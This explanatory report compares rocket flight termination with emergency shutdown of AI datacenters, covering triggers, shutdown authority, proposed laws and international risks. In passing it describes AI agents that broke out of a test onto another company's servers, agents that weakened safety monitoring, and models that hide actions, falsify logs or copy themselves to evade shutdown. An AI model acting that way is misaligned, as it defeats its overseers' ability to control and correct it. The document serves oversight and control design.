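SpaceX reported two later terminations of Starship's upper stage. In November 2023, a leak and fires led all six engines to shut down early, and the safety system then detected a rule violation and destroyed the ship. In January 2025, SpaceX lost contact a little over eight minutes into the flight, and observers saw the ship break apart about three minutes later. It concluded that the safety system had triggered by itself and worked as expected, but there was no telemetry from those last minutes, so the conclusion deserves some caution. Debris fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands and airliners had to divert, so even a termination that works can be dangerous.

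Neither flight showed an obvious fault in the termination system. On Starship's fifteenth flight, in 2026, SpaceX deliberately used the system to destroy a booster after a controlled descent over the Gulf. This was a rare full test of the step that had failed in 2023. It is good evidence that the charges can now break up a booster, but weaker evidence that they would break up a fully fuelled rocket tumbling at high altitude.

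### What could replace the landing point

Designers of AI shutdown systems would have to use warning signs, because no equation turns a few measurements into a forecast of where the harm will occur. The FAA's examples of rules that don't work include those that require knowledge of the future, leave too much to someone's discretion, or need data that may be missing when the rule applies. The candidates below are inferences from these examples and from how datacenters work.

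| Warning sign | Can instruments measure it? | Likely false alarms | Reasonable first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines ignore an order to stop | Yes, with power meters on each rack | Crashed software, a job missing from the records | Open the breakers for those racks |
| Operators lose contact with their controls | Yes, but not the reason | Network faults, expired passwords | Start a countdown |
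| Forbidden network connection | Yes, if there is a list of permitted ones | An outdated list | Cut the outside network |
| Unusually large outgoing traffic | Yes | Backups, a surge in users | Limit the speed, then investigate |
| Unexplained power use | The use, but not the explanation | Tests, cooling, scheduling errors | Investigate |
| Tampering with the termination system | Yes | Unannounced repairs, damaged cables | Open the breakers unless the authority has approved the work |
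| Missed check-ins with the authority | Yes | Cut cables, faults at the authority | Start a countdown |

Losing contact with the controls is an ambiguous sign, because a network fault looks much the same as a model locking people out. A stop order that has no effect is a much clearer sign. If staff tell a job to stop and its racks still draw full power a minute later, something has failed, whether or not the model caused it. The power meters have to be close to the machines to detect this, because a server with eight accelerators might draw 10 kW, which is 0.005% of the load at a 200 MW site and too little to notice on the main meter.

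Network traffic is easy to count, but deciding whether it is "unexplained" takes judgment, which a numerical limit avoids. Suppose a model is one terabyte and the site may send out at most 50 GB a day. A thief using a 100-gigabit link would reach the limit in four seconds, with only 5% of the weights. The limit would still allow ten million answers a day at 4 kB each, which is 40 GB. But a thief who stayed just under the limit could take the whole model in about three weeks, and a busier site would need a higher limit.

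A volume limit would also have been nearly useless against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because commands use very little data. For a test that is supposed to be isolated, the better rule is to cut the network when anything connects to an outside address. Like a line on a range map, this rule can be applied without understanding what the agents are doing. It could have stopped the attack by 11 July if the monitoring could tell the agents' traffic from permitted traffic.

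Power use alone is a poor trigger for termination. The load of a large training run can rise or fall by tens of megawatts within seconds as the accelerators pause and resume, and a dangerous model may use no more electricity than a harmless one.

Tampering is the reason for termination with the best precedent in range safety. The FAA requires a flight to end when the rocket approaches conditions that could disable its termination system and might then violate a safety limit. One example is a spin too fast for the rocket to receive commands. The same reasoning applies well to a datacenter, because waiting for proof of bad intent could mean losing the ability to stop the machines. To reduce false alarms, technicians could schedule repairs with the authority, so that it expects the controller's door to open then.

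Missed check-ins are easy to measure, and the length of the countdown determines how often they cause a false stop. Suppose a site's line fails four times a year, with one failure in 20 lasting more than an hour and one in 200 lasting more than a day. A one-hour countdown would cause a false stop about every five years, and a 24-hour countdown about every 50 years. A second line that follows a different route would make false stops much rarer in either case.

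None of these signs predicts how much harm a system could do. The closest equivalent to the landing point may be the system's reach, meaning all the machines and accounts it could control at a given moment. Like the landing point, reach describes what could happen next, so no one has to guess the model's intentions. Companies already use software that maps which passwords and permissions lead to which machines, so they could set a limit on reach before a test.

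The map would be incomplete, because it cannot include undiscovered security flaws or passwords that nobody knows are stolen. Unlike a rocket, which cannot hide where it will land, a capable model might also hide part of its reach or give the sensors false data. A limit on reach would therefore be one of several triggers. There should still be few of them, because the FAA advises keeping the set of rules small, and each extra trigger adds false alarms to a system in which most alarms are probably false already.

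### Automatic or human

Whether a computer or a person should decide depends mainly on how much time there is and whether anyone can undo the result.

| | Serious harm possible within minutes | Hours or days before serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible stop | Automatic | People decide, and the machines stop if nobody answers in time |
| Irreversible destruction | Automatic reversible stop first, then people decide | Several people decide after an investigation |

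A computer should cut the network automatically when it suspects that weights are being stolen, because a thief with a fast link could copy them before staff work out what the alarm means. Staff can reconnect the network if the computer cuts it by mistake.

The attack on Hugging Face was slow enough for people to decide whether to stop the run. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for checking severe alerts is about 4% of the 13 hours in which the agents spread. A timer could enforce that limit by pausing the run if nobody answered an alert in time, while still letting people prevent an unnecessary stop.

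People are more useful when something happens that nobody planned for. Where a person makes the decision to terminate, the FAA recommends a rule that lets them end an erratic flight for reasons not listed in advance. It also says that human judgment about whether a rocket is behaving erratically is much less reliable than numerical rules, and that companies cannot depend on it for failures they could have foreseen. Datacenter staff should also be free to order a reversible stop for unlisted reasons, because AI systems are newer and less predictable than rockets, and the list of foreseen failures is probably less complete.

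Staff should have less freedom to cancel an automatic stop. Staff at a rocket launch have no time to debate one, but a datacenter manager with a deadline could override one alarm after another. The operator could require a second person from outside the project to approve each override, and keep a record of the reasons.

The case for having a human decide is strongest when the action cannot be undone. One wrong prediction caused the loss of a working KAIROS rocket in five seconds. A similar mistake in an automatic destruct system for AI chips could ruin the chips at every site that used the same limits before anyone noticed. A computer could still recommend destruction or alert the people authorized to order it, but it should not be able to destroy the chips on its own.

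Designers could find bad limits before they do damage by testing automatic triggers as SpaceX did during its changeover. On flights before 2017, its autonomous system ran in "shadow mode", making decisions it had no power to carry out, while the human-operated system stayed in charge. A datacenter's triggers could run the same way for a year, with staff investigating every stop the system would have ordered. If 1,000 sites did this with no false alarms, the designers could be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate was below about one per 330 years at each site. Because real emergencies are so rare, they would learn little about missed stops unless they also staged emergencies without warning the staff.

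## Who holds the authority to terminate

Before a rocket lifts off from a US range, everyone involved knows who can end the flight. Nobody in the United States has comparable authority over an AI datacenter. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress and officials in California proposed several ways to create such authority, but none had become law by early December.

### Authority on a launch range

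At the Space Force's ranges in Florida and California, the range commander is responsible for public safety. A safety officer acts for the commander during a flight and can end it without asking the launch company. Range staff operate the consoles and hold the keys. The company provides the flight termination system, but the commander cannot hand over the duty to protect the public, even to engineers who understand the rocket better than the range staff do.

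A company that cannot meet a safety requirement has to ask for a waiver in writing, and an official entitled to accept the risk has to approve it, which leaves a record of who accepted which risk. United Launch Alliance, for example, received waivers for flights without autonomous termination.

The commander's authority also covers the government's own rockets. In 1986 it was an Air Force officer who destroyed the boosters of NASA's Challenger.

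Under FAA rules for commercial launches, the company that holds the licence is responsible for public safety, even when it relies on a federal range's staff. The US transportation secretary can order a dangerous launch to stop immediately, and the order stays in force while the company contests it. At SpaceX's own site in south Texas, Starship's autonomous system triggers the rocket's destruction if needed, and no government official holds a transmitter that could do so. The FAA reviews the company's safety plans before it licenses the flight.

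A government can have its own officer control the switch, or it can approve the rules in advance and let a machine apply them. Advance approval needs fewer officials, and it works on a rocket because nobody can change the rules during the flight. An AI company, however, could agree on a shutdown plan with its regulator and then ignore it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as co-sponsor, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

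The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. This would leave out a new company that had just started selling a very powerful model, although the department could change the definitions by rule.

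The secretary could issue an order after any of these incidents:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down the system.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
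- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The incident must already have occurred, whereas a range safety officer acts on a prediction of where the rocket will land. That difference is smaller than it looks, because a system can hide its actions or change its restrictions long before it hurts anyone.

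A bigger problem is that the incident must happen outside "structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the law did not apply. The government could have replied that the test was no longer structured once the agents reached another company's servers. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so its drafters probably did not have this case in mind. They could fix the problem by covering any test that affects outsiders.

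The bill would require companies to be able to stop running a system for users, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. It does not mention electricity or training runs, though an order to shut down a system might cover its training. The bill would give the department no control over breakers, network links or usage licences.

After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and the records of what the system did, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then check by audit or inspection. Because the company would have to keep the weights, it could not respond by erasing every copy of their encryption keys, so the bill concerns reversible stops.

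A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking the secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order, which matches the rule for rocket launches. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for restarting the system.

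A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That would soon ruin a company with revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company with $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to pay 15% of that while it contested the order. The department could also ask the attorney general to sue for a court order, which would be harder to ignore.

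### Other proposals in Washington and California

The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident, which is longer than the agents took to get through Hugging Face's systems. A related proposal in *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Ted Lieu, would set a seven-day deadline and give the department 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents.

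Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. According to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post for risk managers, the outline includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". An updated FRONTIER Act would create a federal Office of AI Security and penalise companies for near misses. Bureau of AI objects that phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" require judgement rather than measurement, so whoever holds the authority will have to interpret them under pressure.

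In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that included a kill switch. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that Newsom revived parts of the bill on 18 September 2026. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on several ideas, including a kill switch that an independent organisation would test continually, but it did not create any power to shut down a model. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for certifying such organisations.

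The agency's advice went further than the order asked. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state itself should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and companies should have verified procedures for carrying it out. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

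A California law could matter a great deal because, by the state's count, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California. But many of their datacenters are in other states. California could order a San Francisco company to shut down a datacenter in Texas, but if the company refused, California's police could not go there and cut the power.

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Grounds | Status in early December 2026 |
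|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | One of the listed incidents has occurred | Introduced in the House, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | "Serious and immediate danger" | Outline |
| California's recommendations | State government | An emergency | Advice, with legislation promised for 2027 |

Any federal bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

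### What US officials could do today

Colgan and colleagues concluded that if an AI model had escaped its deployer's control, neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. President Trump, however, has said that people will "always have something to stop" AI systems, Axios reports.

Their paper treats cutting grid power as the last rung of a six-rung ladder, with a different reason why each rung might fail:

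| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company deploying the model | The model hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Revoke credentials or disconnect voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The model has accounts nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
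| 4. Shut down the building | Datacenter operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | Officials miss one connection, or lack clear legal authority |
| 6. Disconnect the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the model moves abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary mid-sized company that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in rented datacenter space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and gives the company false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted model or the hardware, and nobody has a full list of the agent's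 accounts.

The Kill Switch Act might not help here. A mid-sized company could fall below the $500 million threshold, and the original developer could not carry out an order. The datacenter's owner could stop the agent, but the bill does not give the department authority over an owner that offers no AI system of its own.

The paper identifies five ways a power shutdown could fail, including difficulty finding the hardware, backup power that keeps the site running, and several kinds of legal and institutional uncertainty. US electricity rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). Utilities can usually disconnect a customer without notice if its wiring is dangerous, but a datacenter running a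 rogue model may have safe wiring.

Federal emergency powers over electricity are not much more useful, because officials have used them to move datacenters to backup power rather than to stop them. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) describes one such case from July 2026.

The remaining option is a court order. US federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without first hearing the other side, and it can last up to 14 days. Heatmap News notes that an agent might copy itself elsewhere before a judge's order took effect, but government lawyers who had prepared the papers in advance might get an order faster than Colgan and colleagues expect. They would still need to identify a law that the datacenter was breaking, and no such case has been tested in a US court.

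The paper's conclusion applies to a moderately dangerous model on hardware that someone can find. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency, and that cutting power would be useless against an agent that could move faster than officials could issue orders. They also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a model instead of how to do it. This is a fair criticism of the Kill Switch Act, which relies on the company to carry out the shutdown.

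### Comparing the possible holders

No single holder is fast, independent, expert and hard to corrupt. The ratings below are inferences.

| Holder | Speed | Independence | Expertise | How it could abuse or misuse the authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes, once it understands the problem | Very little | Best on the model | By delaying a costly stop |
| Datacenter operator | Minutes | Some, though the developer may be its biggest customer | Best on the building | By cutting off a customer in a dispute |
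| Regulator | Minutes to hours with staff on duty, otherwise days | Good from companies, weaker from politicians | Has to build it | By favouring or punishing companies |
| Military | Fast once it has orders and access | Good from companies, poor from the head of government | Best against armed attackers | By using force against civilians |
| Court | Hours to months | Best | Little | Rarely, though the parties can use delay |
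| Several keyholders | Minutes to hours | Depends on who they are | Can combine several kinds | By refusing to agree |

The developer should always have the authority to stop its own models, because it will usually notice trouble first. But it should not be the only one with that authority. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff had the expertise and authority to stop the test run, and they let it continue.

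A datacenter operator could be a useful second holder of the authority to terminate, because it controls the breakers and does not have to defend the model's reputation. But it often cannot see what a customer's software is doing, so it would need someone else to alert it to a problem. Its contracts would also have to protect it from being sued for an honest mistake.

The regulator most resembles a range commander. It could have a duty officer on call around the clock and direct control of breakers or licences at the largest sites. It would have difficulty getting the expertise, since AI companies pay very well and change their systems often. DW reports that several have agreed to show US authorities new tools and capabilities, which should help. But a range safety officer learns one rocket's limits before each flight, while a regulator might have to understand hundreds of systems at once.

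Soldiers make more sense as guards against a seizure than as holders of the authority to shut down a datacenter. Space Force officers can already destroy rockets, but their authority is very narrow. It applies under published rules, during a few minutes of flight, above an area that people have mostly been told to leave. An army that could enter any datacenter would have a much more dangerous power, and US law generally bars soldiers from domestic law enforcement unless Congress has authorised it.

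Courts are too slow to make the first decision in many emergencies, but they are the best place to review it. Requiring several keyholders to agree takes longer than letting one person decide, so it suits destruction better than a temporary shutdown.

The authority could therefore depend on how long the stop will last. Acting alone, the developer, the datacenter operator or the regulator could order a stop of up to 72 hours. Only a judge could extend it. Destroying hardware would require the regulator, a judge and at least one other official to agree in advance. At a site with $10 billion of hardware, a mistaken or malicious 72-hour stop would cost about $16 million in idle equipment, plus any customer losses.

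### Objections to a government off switch

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act names an official and lists the incidents, but the list is so broad that it does little to clarify when a shutdown would be justified. The actions of the two OpenAI agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring would probably qualify if OpenAI also sold access to their model, because the agents interfered with a monitoring mechanism. The bill requires a response proportionate to the incident, which leaves the secretary to decide whether to suspend one account or shut down a product that millions of people use.

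The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue model that has disabled US air traffic control and locked out its operators by changing the passwords on its own servers. This scenario is a good argument against relying on a switch inside the software, but a much weaker one against a breaker that no password on those servers controls. A switch could still cause a disaster if an attacker triggered it or if officials shut down a model that hospitals needed, and both risks grow as more services depend on a few models.

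Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than people are learning to guard against the risks. A hospital that used a model to read scans or schedule surgery could be in trouble within hours of a shutdown. The Kill Switch Act would require the department to consider this risk when writing its rules, along with the option of moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Hospitals need such backups anyway, because an ordinary power failure can also make a model unavailable.

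A more precise switch would also reduce the harm. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. According to Roll Call, the controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. An emergency order can spare hospitals if the company can separate them from other users.

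The episode is also relevant to political misuse of shutdown powers, because the government took two models away from all their users for part of June without any law written for shutting down AI. A dedicated law with defined grounds, reports to Congress and a right of appeal could restrain officials more than they are now, but only if it also stopped them from using other laws to get the same result.

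There is good reason to worry that officials would stretch such a law. Klass and Owen (2026), in *The President and the Power Grid*, describe how the Trump administration used electricity powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to order ageing coal plants to stay open. In September 2026 a federal appeals court threw out one of these orders, for a plant in Michigan. The court said the Department of Energy's reading of "emergency" invited "frequent federal interventions" without support in the law (Howland 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

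The department issued its first order for that plant in May 2025, so the ruling took about 16 months. The department then issued a seventh order in November 2026 (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). The owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open. An AI company might not survive a shutdown that long, even if it eventually won in court.

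Officials could repeatedly renew a temporary order to close a datacenter, just as they could an order to keep a coal plant open. A 72-hour limit would mean little if the regulator could issue a new order every three days. The law would have to require a judge's approval for a second order based on the same facts. The judge would also need technical advisers who work for neither the government nor the company, because the evidence could consist of millions of lines of logs.

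None of this would stop a government that was willing to ignore its courts. If the authority also controlled breakers or licences directly, such a government could switch off a rival's models or threaten to. This risk is the best argument for splitting control among several bodies, and also a reason to prefer switches that each cover only one site.

The Kill Switch Act would probably not cover a military agency running a model on its own servers for its own use, because the Act covers organisations that offer AI to others and earn revenue from it. A range commander can destroy an Air Force missile as readily as a commercial rocket, and an AI regulator would need equally clear authority over other parts of the government.

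### Sites in other countries

A government can regulate what its own companies do abroad. Rocket Lab needed an FAA licence for its 2017 flight from New Zealand because it was a US company. An order under the Kill Switch Act could similarly require a US developer to switch off its models in a foreign datacenter. If the developer refused or had lost control of them, US officials would depend on the host country's police and utilities to act.

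Other countries might have stronger powers than the United States. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations can allow officials to confiscate or destroy property. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. It is uncertain whether a dangerous model would meet the test before it had done any damage. But the seven-day limit is a good example of how to let ministers act without waiting for Parliament while making them seek its approval soon afterwards.

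Space law gives governments a reason to supervise launches. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space, and a 1972 convention makes a launching country pay for damage that its rockets and satellites cause on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. No comparable treaty makes a country pay for damage that a model in one of its datacenters causes abroad. Such a treaty would give governments more reason to check that their datacenters could be stopped.

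The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that expects superhuman AI to be extremely dangerous, proposes a global "off switch", a set of national systems and commitments that would let governments halt dangerous AI work everywhere. It wants governments to build the technical, legal and institutional means to do this before they agree on whether to use them. They would need to know where the chips are, keep them in monitored datacenters and be able to confirm that the chips had stopped.

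Someone would have to decide who could order a halt. If chips ran only with usage licences signed by k out of n countries, any n − k + 1 countries could stop them by refusing to sign. With five countries and three required signatures, any three could force a stop. Any one country could shut down everyone's chips if all five had to sign, but all five would have to refuse if one signature were enough.

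With only two countries, such as the United States and China, the only choices are to let each stop the other's chips or to let neither stop anything unless both agree. Each would probably find the first too dangerous, and the second would not help if one of them wanted to keep a dangerous model running.

A more realistic arrangement would have each country control the switches on its own territory while foreign inspectors check that they work. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly inspects nuclear sites and can report violations to the UN Security Council, but it cannot shut down a reactor. Inspectors with power meters could quickly tell whether a known datacenter had stopped, but they could not force it to stop, and they would learn nothing about a secret one.

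Without an agreement, a government could only persuade, threaten or attack. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures that one country could in principle take quickly by itself against a catastrophic AI that had spread worldwide: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue one.

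Disabling electronics across a continent with an electromagnetic pulse would require a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, which could also black out hospitals and water systems. Other countries might mistake it for the start of a nuclear war. Shutting down the internet would hurt billions of people, and the datacenters would keep running. A government would have to be nearly certain of the danger before trying either, and by then the model might have had weeks to prepare.

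## Where the rocket comparison holds and where it fails

When a safety officer destroys a rocket, the danger ends once the debris has landed. Shutting down a datacenter stops only the accelerators inside it, and a copy of the model on other hardware can keep running. The comparison is strongest for a model that exists in only one building, and it weakens with every copy elsewhere.

### What outlasts a destroyed datacenter

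Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacenters in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. About six months later, AWS said it could not restore data "hosted exclusively" in one of its three Emirati zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Bahrain sites were effectively offline too. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) also describes the loss as permanent. Customers who also kept a copy in another region could presumably recover their data.

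A company would be reckless to keep only one copy of its most valuable model weights, so destroying a site would normally leave a backup elsewhere. The remaining danger depends on how many accelerators someone needs to run the model.

### Why running a model takes so little hardware

Developers spread the training of a large language model over hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). Running the finished model takes far fewer. A common rule of thumb counts arithmetic operations for a model with N weights, trained on D tokens (short pieces of text):

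training ≈ 6 × N × D

producing one token ≈ 2 × N

Suppose a model has one trillion weights and learns from 20 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. One accelerator performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 9,500 years, so the developer uses 100,000 of them for 35 days. Once the model is trained, the same accelerator can do the arithmetic for one token in about a two-hundredth of a second.

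Memory usually determines the minimum hardware. Six accelerators with 192 GB each can hold a terabyte of weights, and a server with eight also has room for the working data. That server draws roughly 10 kW, about as much as a home charger for an electric car.

Copies of a model that answer separate questions can also run in different buildings or countries, but training needs close links between accelerators so that they can share gradients, the corrections that each one calculates for the weights. Scher and Thiergart note that better methods of training over long distances may weaken this distinction.

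A country with two million accelerators can have at most 20 sites with 100,000 each. But if eight accelerators are enough to run a copy of a model, there could be up to 250,000 places to search. Colgan and colleagues likewise expect the sites that could run a dangerous model to be more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it.

Shutting down the large sites would still help, because the 100,000 accelerators used for training could run 12,500 copies, while 20 hidden servers would have 0.16% of that capacity. Repeating the 35-day training run on those 20 servers would take about 60 years, so the surviving copies could not soon train a successor of the same size. Those copies could still do serious harm, because one server can run many agents at once, and 20 could probably support the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

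### Finding a running model

A range starts tracking a rocket before it leaves the ground. Nobody tracks AI models this way, so investigators may have to trace a model back from the harm it caused. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests tracing a model through its IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in a model's output, might also help. In the paper's optimistic case, the model has reached only a few datacenters that are easy to find. In the pessimistic case, it runs on home computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), and finding every copy may be impossible.

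The paper rates the tracking of chip shipments as ready to use, but gives its lowest rating to hardware that reports its own location and to the monitoring of consumer computers. NVIDIA has since made progress on location-reporting hardware with its location tool. However, a map of every datacenter chip would not show which chips were running the model, and a cloud company may rent the same accelerator to several customers in a day.

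Speed matters as much as visibility, because an agent may copy itself to another site before officials can order a shutdown. A terabyte of weights takes 80 seconds to copy over a 100-gigabit link, but more than two hours over the one-gigabit connection a small office might have. Small sites are harder to find, but copying to them takes longer, so investigators who are already watching have a little time to act.

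A range safety officer has tracking data from the first second of flight and a line on a map that marks when to destroy the rocket. People responding to an AI incident may have no equivalent of either. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. It also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

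Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody knows how many copies exist. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed ways for developers to restrict or withdraw a model after release, but noted that these would be "largely unenforceable" for open models. It recommended that developers of the most advanced models keep control over access. Publishing weights is like launching a rocket in that neither can be undone. Ranges therefore do most of their safety checks before liftoff, and a developer would have to do the same before publication.

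### People and customers on site

Before a launch, range staff clear the danger area and warn ships and aircraft to stay away. They can hold the countdown if a boat strays in. A datacenter has technicians and guards at all hours, and it may contain machines belonging to customers uninvolved in the emergency.

A reversible stop doesn't require an evacuation, as long as the lights, doors and fire alarms keep working. A destruct system that could injure people would have to wait until the building was evacuated. If that took ten minutes, a thief with a fast link could copy the weights seven times before the system acted. Armed intruders could also keep staff inside as hostages, knowing that officials would be reluctant to trigger the system. These are further reasons to use an electronic method if chips are to be permanently disabled at all.

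Evacuating a datacenter doesn't protect the customers who rely on it, but a developer can prepare them for a shutdown. In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer limits how often people can use a misbehaving model but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. It then helps other safety-critical users switch to different systems. Exemptions work for a partial restriction, but a full shutdown would leave every customer dependent on a backup.

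*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that officials are more likely to authorise drastic measures if they know society can cope with the damage. This is plausible, and it matches the reason for clearing a range. An officer who knows the area below is empty has less reason to hesitate to destroy a rocket.

Range staff also know exactly where the rocket is and what surrounds it, whereas a government may not know that a rented hall contains frontier AI compute. A register of sites would help, but it should be confidential because attackers could use it to find the sites.

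### How another country might read a shutdown

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a possible missile attack. Officers brought President Yeltsin the briefcase for authorising a nuclear launch. Norway had announced the flight in advance, but the warning never reached the radar crews.

Launch notices reduce this danger because a country knows when it plans to launch, but no one can give notice of a false trigger at a datacenter. At the error rate used earlier, 100 destruct systems would together have about a 4% chance of a false trigger in any given month. If one happened during a military crisis, the owner's government might suspect sabotage, and the destruct system would have destroyed the hardware and perhaps some of the evidence that the trigger was an accident.

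In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible, because that would shape how other countries responded. Chatham House (2026) recommends diplomatic back-channels like the "red phones" of the Cold War. A government could use one to tell a rival that it had shut down its own site, though the rival might not believe it without other evidence.

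Suspicion would be reasonable, because some strategists expect governments to sabotage each other's AI projects. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argued that a country would threaten to disrupt a rival's project rather than let the rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. The country could secretly spoil training runs, launch cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb datacenters.

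RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to reach a similar prediction. In its simplest model, the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. This result follows from the model's assumed payoffs, so it is weak evidence of what the two governments would do.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr says he thinks the threat to attack a rival's AI sites is not credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. He also argues that each side would grow more paranoid about the other. He prefers promises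 not to attack, combined with better defences.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the race for superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They want governments to discuss their limits, escalate in steps and let each other verify what is happening. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise limits, since no rival has tested how large a cyberattack would bring a US nuclear response.

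Much of the disagreement is about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither side faces sudden defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja think that AI systems doing their own research could give one side a decisive lead within months or years. If they are right, governments will be tempted to act early, but with no better information. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a stable balance requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that seeing them is harder than the theory assumes.

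A destruct system would add to these problems, because a rival with a stolen key could trigger it and the owner might never learn whether the loss was an accident. Some supporters of MAIM might welcome a weakness that both sides shared. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. But a government is unlikely to equip its chips with a device that a rival could use to ruin them.

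The two camps also want different kinds of datacenters. Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities so they can survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to stay visible and warn against hardening that looks like a drastic escalation. Visibility would make sites easier to inspect and shut down under a treaty, but also easier to attack.

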